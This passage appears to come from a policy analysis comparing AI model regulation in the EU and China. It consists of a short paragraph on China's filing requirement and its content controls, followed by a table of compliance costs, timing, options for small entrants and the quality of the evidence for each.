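Filing therefore doesn't generally block Chinese companies from entering the market, but they have to accept a delay and political controls on content. A company that isn't willing to censor its model can't enter at all. Filing comes much closer to blocking foreign models, although their absence is partly due to American companies' own restrictions.

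| Cost | Who bears it | When | What a small entrant can do | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: basic duties above about 10^23 FLOP | Provider of the model | Before release, then updates | Use an existing model, or release its own as open source to reduce the paperwork | No reliable cost estimate |
| EU: stricter duties above 10^25 FLOP | Provider of the model | From training onwards | Train with less compute, or build on another company's model | Estimates for other categories only |
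| EU: duties after fine-tuning | Company that modifies the model | When it passes a third of the original compute | Choose a model with published training details | Clear rules, few known cases |
| China: filing | Provider with its own or a modified model | Mostly before public launch | Call a filed model and register | Anecdotal on time and cost; nothing on refusals |
| China: registration | Company behind the application | Before public launch | Avoid changing the model's parameters | One consultancy's account of local practice |
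| China: entry with a foreign model | Foreign company and its Chinese partner | Before launch, possibly for years | Switch to a filed Chinese model | Mostly Apple's case and lawyers' experience |
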